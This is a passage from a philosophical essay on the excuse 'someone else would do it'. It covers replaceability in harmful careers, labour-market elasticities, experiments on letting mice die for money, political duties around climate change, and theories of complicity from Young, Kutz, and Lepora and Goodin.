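Comparing Sophie with her replacement also ignores what the replacement would otherwise have been doing. If he leaves another job, someone has to replace him there too. Benjamin Todd and MacAskill were among the founders of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) called the comparison with one replacement the Simple Analysis. His Sophisticated Analysis adds up the effects of every step in the chain of replacements.

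Suppose Sophie turns down the oil company, and Tom takes the job and leaves a firm that builds wind farms. The firm replaces him with Una, who has been teaching physics, and her school can't find anyone to replace her. Sophie's refusal has left the school without a physics teacher, though we would conclude that it achieved nothing if we compared only Sophie and Tom. Sophie might then take the teaching job herself. All the jobs would be filled again, and the effect of her choices would depend on how well each person does the new job compared with whoever would otherwise have had it.

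The chain of replacements can also make refusing look better. If Tom had come from a coal company that couldn't replace him, Sophie's refusal would have left the coal industry with one fewer worker. "Someone else would do it" is therefore an incomplete prediction, because it leaves out what that person would stop doing.

### A fifth of a worker

Nobody can follow such a chain person by person. Economists instead compare the number of jobs an industry would have with and without Sophie in its labour market. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan worked through this comparison in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (80,000 Hours, 2014). The difference depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which employers cut jobs when wages rise by one per cent, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work increases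 with the same rise.

Suppose these are 0.5 and 2, in an industry with 1,000 engineers, and one engineer withdraws.

1. Employers are one engineer short, so they raise wages slightly, by p per cent.
2. At the higher wage they want 0.5p per cent fewer engineers, which is 5p people.
3. The higher wage also attracts 2p per cent more engineers, which is 20p people.
4. Between them, these changes have to close a gap of one engineer, so 5p + 20p = 1, and p is 0.04.
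5. So the industry loses 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 of a job, and newcomers make up the other 0.8.

In general:

fall in employment = elasticity of demand ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply) = 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2

Most employers won't change their plans over one applicant, but if a thousand withdrawals would eliminate two hundred jobs in the industry, then one withdrawal eliminates a fifth of a job in expectation. That figure is an average, like Kagan's one chicken per purchase. Someone who knows that employers are nowhere near changing their plans could object, as Budolfson does about T-shirts, that her own expected effect is smaller.

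O'Keeffe-O'Donovan considered a worker who joins an industry, but for such small changes, leaving has the same effect in reverse. His estimates vary a great deal with the kind of work:

| Labour market | Jobs lost if one worker withdraws |
|---|---|
| Licences or training places fix the number of posts | About 0 |
| Workers can easily move to other industries, as in banking | Less than 0.5 |
| Employers and workers respond equally to wages | 0.5 |
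| Workers strongly prefer this field, as in charities | 0.5 to 1 |
| Employers can't find enough people who are good enough | Close to 1 |

Real elasticities are hard to measure. In studies of nurses, estimates of the elasticity of supply to a single hospital range from 0.1 to 3.8. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, one nurse's withdrawal could therefore eliminate anywhere from 0.12 to 0.83 jobs.

The last row of the table comes from the blogger Ben Kuhn, who points out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms don't have a fixed number of posts to fill. He says that the trading firm Jane Street takes every qualified person it can find, so a trader who turns it down leaves it with one fewer trader. Paul Christiano, who had written his own analysis of replaceability, replied in the comments that a firm's standards aren't fixed either. If good people leave finance, the work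 becomes more profitable for those who remain, and firms start to hire people they would previously have rejected. He thought the final effect would be much closer to the ordinary calculation. Todd, also in the comments, put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8 of a job.

The number of jobs isn't the whole difference, because Sophie may do the work better or worse than her replacement, or more or less carefully. Suppose the replacement would do 10 units of harm a year, and treat the 0.8 as an 80 per cent chance that there would be a replacement. If Sophie refuses, the expected harm is 8 units. So:

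- If she takes the job and does it exactly as the replacement would, she adds 2 units of harm.
- If she is ten per cent more productive, and the harm comes from what the company produces, she does 11 units and adds 3.
- If she is careful enough to do only 8 units, she adds nothing.

Her skill matters more than one might expect, since being ten per cent better at the job increases the harm she adds by half. The calculation also exposes a gap in MacAskill's argument. He says that Sophie makes nobody worse off as long as she does no more harm than her replacement, which is true only if a replacement is certain. On these numbers she has to do a fifth less harm just to break even, before anyone counts her donations. (MacAskill mentions in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than he describes, but says that this doesn't affect the basic philosophical point.)

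The 2 units might be smaller because the jobs that disappear are likely to be those the employer values least, which may do less harm than the average job. The company could also ask its remaining engineers to work longer hours. On the other hand, employers usually offer a job to the candidate they think is best, so someone with an offer is probably better at the work than the next candidate. In a harmful industry, a gifted but reluctant employee can do more damage than an enthusiastic but mediocre one. George the chemist may be an exception. In Williams's original story, his replacement would work with far greater zeal, so George could slow the research by taking the job, though doing so might compromise his integrity.

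### What 80,000 Hours took back

In *The replaceability effect*, published by 80,000 Hours in March 2012, Seb Farquhar imagined becoming an investment banker and giving away half his income. If he turned the job down, someone less interested in ethics would take it and give away very little. Farquhar accepted that he would still do some harm, but thought it would be much less than people might first guess. He also doubted that his choice would encourage anyone else to think well of banking, since he would have to be "a particularly messianic figure" to have that effect.

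Three years later, Todd apologised in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He wrote that the organisation had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. In a comment on Kuhn's post, he had denied that it ever said this. Some readers had wrongly ignored the harm they would do in finance, while others had wrongly decided that they would be of little use to a good charity because someone else would do the work. Todd worried that the second mistake had put people off applying to charities, including 80,000 Hours.

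According to Todd, the argument shows only that a worker's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If a job does a lot of harm, half of that harm is still a lot. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, the first choice may be much better than the second, and the second choice is free to work elsewhere if the first takes the job. He also gave a moral reason, that it's wrong to shoot somebody even if a hit man is about to do it anyway. He still defended the point about donors, because so few people give away 30 per cent of their income that the money very probably wouldn't have gone to charity otherwise.

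The organisation's later advice is more cautious still, although MacAskill is one of its authors. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises against careers with seriously harmful direct effects "in the vast majority of cases", even if the benefits seem greater than the harms. The authors give five reasons:

1. The work may violate people's rights.
2. It may have hidden costs, such as damage to the worker's character and reputation, or making the job more acceptable to others.
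3. People who expect unusually large benefits from a harmful job have probably overestimated them.
4. Consequentialism may be false. In a survey the authors cite, only 220 of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned towards it.
5. There is often a harmless job nearby that is almost as good.

Farquhar's messianic figure has apparently been forgotten, since the second reason includes the effect on other people that he dismissed.

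The authors allow exceptions. Their rough impression of the literature is that many people would permit a serious harm if the benefits were a hundred times larger, though stricter people would require a thousand times and less strict people only ten. They give the example of a financier who donates $50,000 a year to a malaria charity. They estimate that the donation does as much good as giving up to $4 million to randomly chosen Americans, and that an average finance job does about $70,000 of harm a year, so the benefits are over fifty times larger. Because that is less than a hundred, they also ask whether the harm is intended, whether the people who bear it consent, and whether anyone is being exploited. They think some finance jobs pass, but that weapons development probably doesn't and oil and gas might not either. MacAskill had named both of those industries in 2013 as examples of controversial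 careers. The authors now treat Schindler's case as an exception because it was an emergency.

This advice reduces replaceability to a remark that the $70,000 figure is probably too high, partly because it doesn't fully account for replacement. That seems about right for most jobs. If one person's withdrawal would reduce employment in an industry by between a fifth and four-fifths of a job, replacement lowers the harm she is responsible for adding but seldom comes close to removing it. The advice also recommends particular caution for anyone who stands to gain money or status from the harmful choice, and a person who wants the salary has an obvious motive to feel sure that someone else would take the job.

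### When a replacement is certain

These arguments don't help the clerk who refuses to post the eviction notice, because she isn't withdrawing from a labour market and already knows who would post it instead. Venkatesh argues that the appeal to expected difference fails in cases like hers, even if it works for tiny acts.

When Kagan's chicken buyer has a smaller chance of making a difference, the difference would be larger, so the expected effect stays the same. But the clerk's notice leads to only one eviction, however small the chance that nobody else would post it. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, posting the notice adds an expected thousandth of an eviction.

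Gibbard's sum gives the same result. Let h(k) be the harm when k clerks are willing to post the notice. One willing clerk is enough for the eviction to go ahead, so h(1) − h(0) is a whole eviction and every later difference, such as h(2) − h(1), is zero. If the clerk had no idea how many of her colleagues were willing, she might think her own willingness could make any of these differences, including the first. But she knows that one colleague is willing, so she can rule out the first difference, which is the only one that includes any harm.

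Venkatesh adds that even real doubt about whether George would be replaced may not give him an overall reason to refuse the job. George can't be sure that another chemist would take it, which gives him some reason to refuse. But another chemist might also do more dangerous research than George would, which gives him some reason to accept, and these reasons could cancel out.

Near-certain replacement is probably rarer for jobs than for individual tasks. Where licences fix the number of posts, someone who turns one down can be fairly sure that another person will get it. In most other labour markets, there is a real chance that the work won't get done if someone refuses a job. But a manager who needs a form signed or a notice posted can usually find someone else in the organisation to do it, so an employee who says that a colleague would do the task anyway is often right.

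### Ten chemists

Suppose, then, that the replacement is certain. Whether that excuses anyone depends partly on why the replacement would do it.

A tobacco company wants a chemist to make its cigarettes more addictive. Ten chemists could do the work, and the company will approach them one at a time until one accepts. All ten would like the salary, but each would give it up to keep the product off the market. None of them knows her place in the queue or what the others think. The first chemist takes the job because she assumes that someone after her would accept it. She is right, since the other nine would have reasoned the same way, and the company gets its cigarette even though all ten wanted to stop it.

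Now suppose the ten chemists know their places in the queue and know that they all feel the same. The tenth has nobody behind her, so if she is asked, she refuses, because her refusal will stop the product. The ninth knows this, so she can't say that someone else would do it, and she refuses too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth and so on back to the first, so none of them has the excuse any more, although the job, the salary and the chemists are the same.

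The excuse becomes true again if the tenth chemist doesn't care about addiction and would take the job, because then none of the nine ahead can keep the product off the market by refusing. Doubt about whether the others would refuse reduces the effect of a refusal more gradually. If each of the nine behind the first chemist has an independent 5 per cent chance of accepting, her refusal has a 63 per cent chance of keeping the product off the market. If each has a 30 per cent chance, that falls to 4 per cent.

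"Someone else would do it" can be true for two different reasons. If the others don't care about the harm, refusing is futile, at least as a way of preventing it. If they do care, and would accept only because they expect one another to, then the claim is true only because of those expectations, which they might change by talking to each other. If one of ten chemists in that position takes the job, she can truthfully say that her refusal alone would not have stopped the product. It doesn't follow that she did nothing wrong, because any of the other nine could have said the same in her place, and together they could have stopped the product by giving up one salary, which each of them valued less than stopping it.

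Farquhar had considered a version of this objection in *Collective Action*, published by 80,000 Hours in July 2012. He imagined altruistic graduates who all agree that an industry is harmful but all join it to donate, producing a result none of them wants. He replied that graduates choose their jobs one after another and can see what earlier ones did. As more of them join, a newcomer is more likely to displace another donor, and the easy ways of making the industry less harmful are already taken. At some point it's no longer worth joining. This is a reasonable answer for donors, whose advantage over their replacements shrinks as their numbers grow. It doesn't help the chemists, because there is only one post and the first chemist needs to know about the people behind her in the queue.

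### Mice and money

Economists have tested how readily people use the excuse, mostly by offering them money to let mice die. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech had people choose between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Participants first saw a picture of a mouse and a video of the killing, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. Of the 124 who decided alone, 46 per cent would let the mouse die for €10 or less. In other sessions buyers and sellers bargained, and a mouse died whenever they agreed on a price. Willingness to kill was substantially higher in these markets, according to the abstract in Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013). Falk connected this with the saying "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will", the University of Bonn reported in *Researchers present causal evidence on how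 markets affect moral values* (2013).

That experiment didn't test the excuse alone, because its markets differed from private decisions in several ways, including that traders could trade repeatedly while people on their own decided once. When Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir had people make both kinds of decision repeatedly, the difference in results disappeared.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the excuse more directly, without a market. They put 128 people into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. All eight members chose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. Anyone who chose to kill received €10, and if even one person did, all eight mice died. The researchers compared them with 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse (apparently the same people as in *Morals and Markets*, since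 the number of people and the percentage who chose to kill both match).

| | Chose the money | Mice that died |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding alone** | 46.0% | 46% |
| **Groups of eight** | 58.6% | All |

The difference in choices is moderate and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the difference for the mice is very large. The researchers also asked people in the groups how likely it was that the other seven had all refused, which would make their own choice decisive. Those who thought this less likely were more likely to take the money.

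This is how people would behave if they cared about the difference they made. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the others have all refused has a 10 per cent chance of saving eight mice by refusing too, so she should take the €10 unless the mice are worth more than €100 to her. About half the participants put the chance at 10 per cent or less. Their excuse was much better than most of them realised, perhaps because people are bad at multiplying seven chances together. If 58.6 per cent of people take the money, the chance that seven others all refuse is about 0.2 per cent, and the mice would have to be worth roughly €4,800 to justify refusing. But 17.9 per cent of those who were certain that their choice made no difference still refused the money.

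In a second experiment, Falk and colleagues had participants choose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. They again found more selfish choices in groups. In one version, participants took turns choosing. Once they learned that someone before them had taken the money, almost nobody tried to save the donation.

Bartling and Özdemir studied whether social norms limit the use of this excuse. In the abstract of their 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, they reported that people didn't use the excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly when there was no such norm. In the 2023 journal version, which has the same title, they said more cautiously that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

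A later market experiment gives less reason to rely on norms. Giorgia Romagnoli and her colleagues compared markets in which each person trades a single unit with markets in which people can trade many, so someone else can make a trade that a scrupulous trader refuses. In a summary for a seminar at the University of Bologna, they reported that morals eroded completely in the markets with many units, mainly because traders believed others would trade anyway, and that changes in social norms didn't explain the erosion. Traders with experience of these markets also underestimated how moral other people were.

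In the newest study, *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) surveyed 2,414 people in Germany about everyday purchases, such as the choice between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey with far lower emissions. For one in five participants, the researchers carried out one of the choices, either paying them the money saved or donating to a charity that cuts emissions. Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might, and others read that their seat might stay empty. In preliminary results, both statements led more people to choose the cheaper, dirtier option, and the one about the empty seat had the stronger effect. The statements differ on whether the seat would be filled, but both imply that the plane would fly whatever the passenger decided.

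People who think the excuse is sound can accept all of these results. In the groups of eight, those who refused gave up €10 and saved no mice. They wasted their money if all that matters is the difference their choice made, but they may have done the right thing if other things matter too. We can't tell which view is correct by counting dead mice. A norm against using the excuse doesn't show that the excuse is bad either, since norms can be mistaken.

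The experiments are better evidence about the excuse's factual premise, that someone else would do it. Romagnoli's traders were too quick to believe this. In the groups of eight it was true, but largely because the participants made it true for one another. Falk and colleagues estimate that if the same people had each decided alone about eight mice, only 8.9 per cent would have taken the money. In a group, those few make the excuse true for people who care slightly more about the mice, who then make it true for people who care more still.

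## The view that the act is innocent and the duty is political

The inefficacy argument is about a person's own contribution to the harm, so she can accept it and still think she should try to change the laws and institutions under which millions of people contribute. Some philosophers think that she should, and that in the meantime she may go on driving or buying the shirts.

### Driving for fun

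In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling SUV on a Sunday just for pleasure. He chooses an unnecessary drive so that the driver can't plead that she has to get to work. He then tests a series of moral principles and argues that each is either false or doesn't forbid the drive.

Sinnott-Armstrong denies that the Sunday drive violates the obvious principle that we must not harm others. He argues that the drive is neither necessary for climate change, which will happen anyway, nor sufficient for it. He admits that an act can cause harm without being either. Suppose five people are pushing a car with a passenger inside towards a cliff, although three would be enough, and a sixth joins in. He thinks the sixth is a cause of the passenger's death, because she intends it and because what she does is unusual. We pick out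 unusual conditions as causes, which is why we say that the match, not the oxygen, caused the fire. But the Sunday driver doesn't intend to change the climate, and Sunday driving isn't unusual. He compares her to someone who pours a quart of water into a flooding river because she doesn't want to carry it.

This is the weakest part of his case. One objection, from an outline of *It's Not My Fault* written for students, is that the sixth person might be pushing for the exercise, knowing someone is in the car. She doesn't intend the death, but she surely shares responsibility for it. Another objection in the outline is that owning slaves was once usual. Sinnott-Armstrong can answer that a slave owner's acts are sufficient to harm his slaves, so it doesn't matter how common those acts are. That answer doesn't help with the reluctant torturer, whose press is neither necessary nor sufficient for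 severe pain. She wants only her salary, and if torture became common enough, her press would apparently no longer count as a cause of anyone's suffering.

Sinnott-Armstrong could give up this account of causes and say only that nobody would be better off if the driver stayed at home. He says something close to this about the principle that we must not make problems worse. He holds that climate change is worse only if more people or animals suffer, and he denies that one drive has that effect. That claim repeats premise 1, which people who think the drive makes an expected difference will reject.

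The other principles he tests mostly don't depend on the effects of a single drive:

| Principle | Why he thinks it doesn't forbid the drive |
|---|---|
| Don't emit greenhouse gases | It would forbid breathing out |
| Don't harm anyone intentionally | The driver intends no harm |
| Don't act in ways that express a vice | Driving for fun isn't a vice if it harms nobody |
| Don't do what ought to be illegal | Even if the petrol tax ought to be higher, nobody has to send the government the difference |
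| Don't join a group whose acts together cause harm | If everyone in an airport is talking so loudly that people miss their flights, one more person may talk loudly too |
| Don't do what would be disastrous if everyone did it | It would be disastrous if nobody had children, but each of us may decide not to |

Sinnott-Armstrong allows that it may be morally better not to drive, and that people who regularly waste fuel should perhaps feel guilty about it. He denies only that they violate an obligation. But if staying at home is better because of climate change, then the harm provides some reason to refrain, contrary to the inefficacy argument. In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) defend the narrow claim that there is no moral requirement to refrain from emitting reasonable amounts of greenhouse gas solely for enjoyment.

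He does think that citizens have an obligation to make their governments act. If a bridge is unsafe, the government ought to repair it. If it doesn't, I needn't repair the bridge myself, or even fill in one crack, although the bridge would be safe if everybody filled in one. I ought to press the government to repair it. So he thinks it is better to enjoy a Sunday drive while campaigning to ban such drives than to give up the car and do nothing else. He doesn't think this is hypocritical, just as it isn't hypocritical to accept a tax break that one would vote to abolish.

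Governments can do things that drivers can't. *Individual Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Climate Change* (Galvin and Harris, 2014) describes a 2009 European Union directive that was meant to move the whole bloc towards cleaner fuels. Canada, which produces oil from tar sands, objected, and so did the United States, under pressure from oil lobbyists. The European Commission then proposed dropping the provisions that would have curbed the dirtiest fuels. No motorist's choice of fuel could have had an effect on that scale, though a citizen who wrote to her government about the directive would have faced opposition from the oil lobby.

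### Responsibility without blame

Iris Marion Young came to a similar position by thinking about sweatshops. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) follows one supply chain from J.C. Penney, an American department store. The store bought clothes through an importer, which passed the store's requirements to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which divided the work among small factories and people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Factory owners at the bottom of such chains are often close to insolvency, so they have some excuse for paying workers so little.

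Young thought that the usual way of assigning responsibility, which she called the liability model, couldn't deal with harms of this kind. Under that model, people are responsible if their voluntary acts caused a harm and they have no excuse. She kept it for managers who break labour laws or hire thugs to beat workers, but added a "social connection model" for everyone else whose actions contribute to the system.

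| | Liability | Social connection |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is responsible** | Particular culprits, and by implication nobody else | Everyone whose actions contribute |
| **What is at fault** | A departure from normal conditions | The normal conditions themselves |
| **Main concern** | Punishing or compensating for the past | Changing what happens next |
| **Each person's part** | Traceable to her own acts | Impossible to separate from other people's |
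| **How she discharges it** | By accepting punishment or paying compensation | Only by acting with others |

A shopper who hates sweatshops is responsible in this second sense for the same reason as one who has never thought about them. Both buy clothes in the ordinary way, and Young says taking part is in many cases difficult or impossible to avoid. She isn't blaming the shopper, so there is nothing for the shopper's opposition to excuse. Boycotting the shops doesn't discharge the responsibility either, because one person's refusal to buy wouldn't change the factories.

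Young drew part of this idea from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that citizens are politically responsible for what their state does in their name, even if they took no part in it, because they can't dissolve their membership as they could a business partnership. In a 2004 article, Young argued that the responsibility comes from taking part in shared economic and social processes rather than from citizenship, so it can cross borders. This account fits people who need clothes better than it fits the reluctant torturer, who could resign.

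Nobody can work against every injustice she is connected to in this way. Orange Pill Wiki's *Responsibility for Justice*, a summary of Young's posthumous book of that name, lists the four considerations she gave for deciding how much each person should do:

- **Power:** how much influence the person has over the process. The head of purchasing at a large retailer has far more than a shopper.
- **Privilege:** how much she gains from the present arrangements. People who gain a lot can usually give some of it up without hardship.
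- **Interest:** how much she stands to gain from change. Garment workers stand to gain the most, so Young thought that they share the responsibility even though they are the victims.
- **Collective ability:** whether she belongs to a union, a church, a student society or some other group that is already able to act.

These considerations often point to different people. The workers have the greatest interest and very little power, and where they aren't free to organise, Young says they can do their part only with support from people far away. Someone can also use the considerations to choose between causes, but not to work out when she has done enough. Young accepted that this leaves people a good deal of discretion. She distinguished a duty, which prescribes particular acts, from a responsibility, which requires people to seek a result and leaves the means to their judgement.

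It is hard to keep blame out of this view for long. If a shopper knows about her responsibility and ignores it for ten years, it seems fair to blame her for that, as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in her foreword to Young's book. Curzon (2015), in *Expanding Individualism*, goes further, arguing that Young's attempt to describe a non-moral kind of responsibility fails and that people can be blameworthy for how they come to be involved in such harms. Young avoided blame for a practical reason, which is that people who feel accused look for someone else to accuse. That may be a good reason for campaigners to avoid blame, but it doesn't show that nobody is at fault.

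### Building something that can act

Another difficulty is that Young asks individuals to seek a result that none of them can produce alone, so a tireless campaigner could fail because others are indifferent. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, proposes a duty that doesn't depend on success. Borrowing an idea from the philosopher Stephanie Collins, she argues that each person should take steps towards creating or reforming a body that can prevent the harm, and should adjust those steps to what others do. Someone would begin by finding out which institutions exist and why they aren't working, and might then join a party, put pressure on the government or help to found a new organisation.

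Kahn prefers this to a rule that everyone should hold back, and one of her examples shows why. Twenty people release chemical A into a lake, thirty release chemical B and forty release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but the three together produce a gas that kills six people. One of Parfit's principles would require only the smallest group that could prevent the deaths, the twenty who release A, to hold back. Kahn objects that this is unfair to the twenty, and that it fails if even one of them disobeys.

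We can put numbers on the second problem. If each of the twenty has an independent 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 36 per cent. If the rule applies to all ninety people, the victims are safe as long as at least one of the three groups holds back completely, which has a 56 per cent chance of happening. A law that raised compliance to 99.9 per cent would protect the victims 98 per cent of the time even if it applied only to the twenty, and it could make the other seventy share the burden. Kahn expects laws to achieve higher compliance because some people respect the government's authority, others fear punishment, and both can be more confident that their neighbours will comply. Where several rules would work, a government can also choose one for everyone to follow.

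But laws can take years to pass. When serious harm is close and political action would come too late, Kahn thinks people also have a temporary duty of restraint. They should avoid the kinds of acts that are likely to help cause the harm, provided that it is still uncertain whether the harm will happen and that enough restraint could prevent it. People with strong reasons can be exempt, such as disabled drivers in a city centre otherwise closed to petrol and diesel cars. Once good rules are in force, the duty of restraint ends, and people should instead obey the rules and make sure the authorities enforce them.

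On Kahn's view, the Sunday drive isn't innocent as long as governments are failing and restraint could still help prevent some of the harm. She calls this duty of restraint short-term, but governments have been failing on climate change for decades, so the duty could last most of a driver's life.

Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, thinks restraint should come first. She is replying to Elizabeth Cripps, who argues that even unorganised people can be responsible as a group for harm they could foresee and avoid, and that each person's main duty is to promote collective action. Placani imagines ten strangers in a subway car, each holding a strap. They don't know that the straps are connected to a rope slowly tightening around an innocent person's neck. She says each should let go when they see what is happening, and that the same would be true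 if there were a billion of them.

Nearly everyone will agree about the ten. But each of them supplies about a tenth of the pressure, so letting go plainly helps, whereas one person in a billion letting go would relieve the victim of almost nothing. Someone who shares Sinnott-Armstrong's view can say that this difference explains our confidence about the small case. He can add that a passenger who silently lets go does less for the victim than one who holds on but shouts to the others. Of course, a passenger can let go and shout, so she need not choose when restraint takes this little effort. The choice matters more when restraint uses up money or time that would have gone into politics.

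### One letter and one drive

The student outline also states the main objection to the political view, which is that if one drive is too small to matter, so is one vote or one letter to a politician. The law will be the same whether or not I write, so by the inefficacy argument, the harm gives me no reason to write. Sinnott-Armstrong's defense of the driver therefore seems to excuse citizens who do nothing as well.

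The simplest reply is that political acts make a larger expected difference. Suppose an election will decide whether a country passes a law that cuts emissions by a billion tonnes. Parfit puts a voter's chance of deciding an election in a large marginal state at one in a hundred million. At those odds, a vote for the law prevents an expected ten tonnes of emissions, as much as giving up a thousand drives that emit ten kilograms each. This is a good argument for putting politics first, but it can't show that driving is innocent, because anyone who counts tiny chances for the vote has to count them for the drive too. In a safe state, where the chance might be a thousand times smaller, the vote would prevent an expected ten kilograms, the same as giving up one drive.

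Another reply is that people should vote and write letters because good laws would follow if most people did. Kahn can give this reply, since she compares moral principles by what would happen if most people, though not all, complied with them, but Sinnott-Armstrong can't, because he rejects the same kind of reasoning when he says that nobody has to fill in a crack in the bridge. If the reply works, it also supports restraint, which is why Kahn accepts both duties.

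A better reply for Sinnott-Armstrong is that some political acts differ from drives. A driver who stays at home doesn't change how many other people drive, unless they notice and copy her. But organising consists largely of changing what other people do, and an organiser can find out how many of them are willing before she gives up very much, like a hunter who phones the other hunters before going after the stag. She can also choose to work in a small group. If thirty members of a union branch are each as likely to vote for a motion as against it, one more member has about a one in seven chance of breaking a tie. This makes collective ability the most useful of Young's four considerations for someone who worries about making no difference.

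This reply applies to the reluctant torturer, who could sound out the colleague at the next machine, and to many employees and union members. It applies much less well to a voter in a safe state who belongs to no organisation and signs a petition that already has two million names. If she has a duty to sign, it can't rest on what her signature is likely to change. It must have some other basis, which may also give her a reason not to drive the SUV.

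## The view that taking part is wrong in itself

The voter in a safe state could say that signing the petition makes her part of something good that two million people are doing, and that driving the SUV would make her part of something bad. People who reason like this deny premise 3 of the inefficacy argument. They think that taking part in a harm counts against an act even if the act does nothing to cause the harm.

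### The airmen over Dresden

In February 1945, Allied bombers set the centre of Dresden on fire and killed tens of thousands of people. The philosopher Christopher Kutz uses the raids as a central example in *Complicity* (2000) and describes them as inhumane and strategically worthless. About eight thousand airmen took part, so many that the firestorm would have been just as bad without any one of them. Each airman could therefore ask a survivor why he should be blamed, since he made no difference.

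Kutz argues that if people are accountable only for the effects of their own acts, then none of the airmen is accountable for the firestorm. And since an air force consists only of people, nobody is. He thinks we should reject the assumption that leads to this result.

He replaces it with what he calls the Complicity Principle, which Herlinde Pauer-Studer quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018). Under this principle, someone who intentionally participates in a wrong others do, or in the harm they cause, is accountable for everything they do together, regardless of how much difference she makes. An airman is therefore accountable for the whole firestorm, rather than for an eight-thousandth of it or for the few houses under his own bombs.

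In Kutz's sense, a person participates intentionally by intending to do their part in something a group does together. His innocent example is a picnic for which one friend buys the wine and the other the cheese. Only one of them can say "I bought the wine", but both can say "we had a picnic", because each did her shopping for the sake of the picnic. Likewise, only the navigator plots his plane's course, but he can say "we burned Dresden" along with the thousands of others who took part.

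The navigator isn't necessarily as much to blame as the commander who ordered the raid. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of the same book, Kutz treats the intention to participate as a threshold. Anyone who crosses it is accountable in some form, which depends on her position and on who is holding her to account. Peter Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, says that an airman should regret the raid, keep it in mind, admit his part in it, examine his own conduct, and perhaps work for good relations with Germany after the war. Someone who was at home in Iowa that night owes none of this. Levine thinks there would be something morally wrong with an airman who didn't care what had happened because his part in it hadn't changed the number of dead.

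The airman's excuse may be false in any case. In Parfit's example of two people who shoot a man at the same moment, neither makes a difference to whether he dies, but it would be odd to say that neither caused his death. Perhaps the airmen are accountable because they all helped to cause the fire, and their intentions matter less than Kutz thinks. Whether accountability depends on causation or intention matters a great deal for people who help with a project they reject, though little for an airman who believed in the raid.

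### Doing the work and rejecting the aim

The reluctant torturer can deny that she intends to do her part in anything. She can say that she goes to work, presses a button and collects her pay, and that the torture is the regime's project, not hers.

Kutz discusses two people who might say something similar. One is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. He may be sceptical about the company's aims, but Kutz thinks his constant interaction with it is enough to make him a participant. The other is Miriam, who leans towards pacifism but works in a university laboratory on technology that will probably end up in weapons. The Defense Department pays for the research, but she says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that the best explanation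 of her disclaimer is that she has already accepted that she is implicated. This last point is unfair to Miriam, because it would treat any denial as an admission.

Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people are so good at rationalising that they feel no tension between what they do all day and how they describe it. She suggests looking at the person's role instead. A basketball player can commit a foul and still be playing basketball, but not if he rejects the rules that make the game what it is. Similarly, someone whose professional role depends on an institution's basic principles can't coherently claim the role and disown the principles. Pauer-Studer applies this to Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS courts who prosecuted concentration-camp officers for corruption and unauthorised killings. His authority to pursue justice came from the SS, however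 seriously he took it.

A simpler test for the reluctant torturer may be what she does if her button sticks. If she presses it again or calls a technician to protect her pay, she is making sure that the victims get their thousandth turn. That looks like an intention to do her part, even though she wishes the whole thing would fail. If she is glad that the button stuck and keeps quiet, she looks less like a participant. Schindler went further and deliberately ran his munitions factories badly. So on Kutz's view a person's opposition can matter, but only if it affects how she does the work.

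The test misses some people, though. A shopkeeper sells the torturers their wire, knowing what it is for. He would be just as happy if they used it for fencing, and if it snapped he would do nothing about it. He doesn't intend to do his part in the torture, but most people would think he bears some blame for it.

### Knowledge without a shared purpose

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin would call the shopkeeper complicit. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) they argue that a person is complicit if she contributes to someone else's wrong and knows that she does, or could and should have known. She need not share the wrongdoer's purpose or join him in anything. Hugo Slim's (2013) review of the book retells the incident that prompted it. After Lepora gave a medical talk in a poor country at war, a young soldier asked her whether he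 should use a condom when he raped someone. She said yes, and later wondered whether her answer made her complicit in his rapes.

They use the word more narrowly than Kutz does. In a summary of their book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they limit complicity to secondary contributions to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit a wrong together are "co-principals", and each is fully responsible for it. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as those who pardon a wrong that is entirely in the past, are not complicit, though their conduct may be wrong for other reasons. The airmen and the reluctant torturer would presumably be co-principals, since their acts are part of the bombing and the torture. The shopkeeper and the technician who repairs the buttons would be complicit.

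Lepora and Goodin think that complicity comes in degrees. Joseph Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for how much blame someone deserves:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

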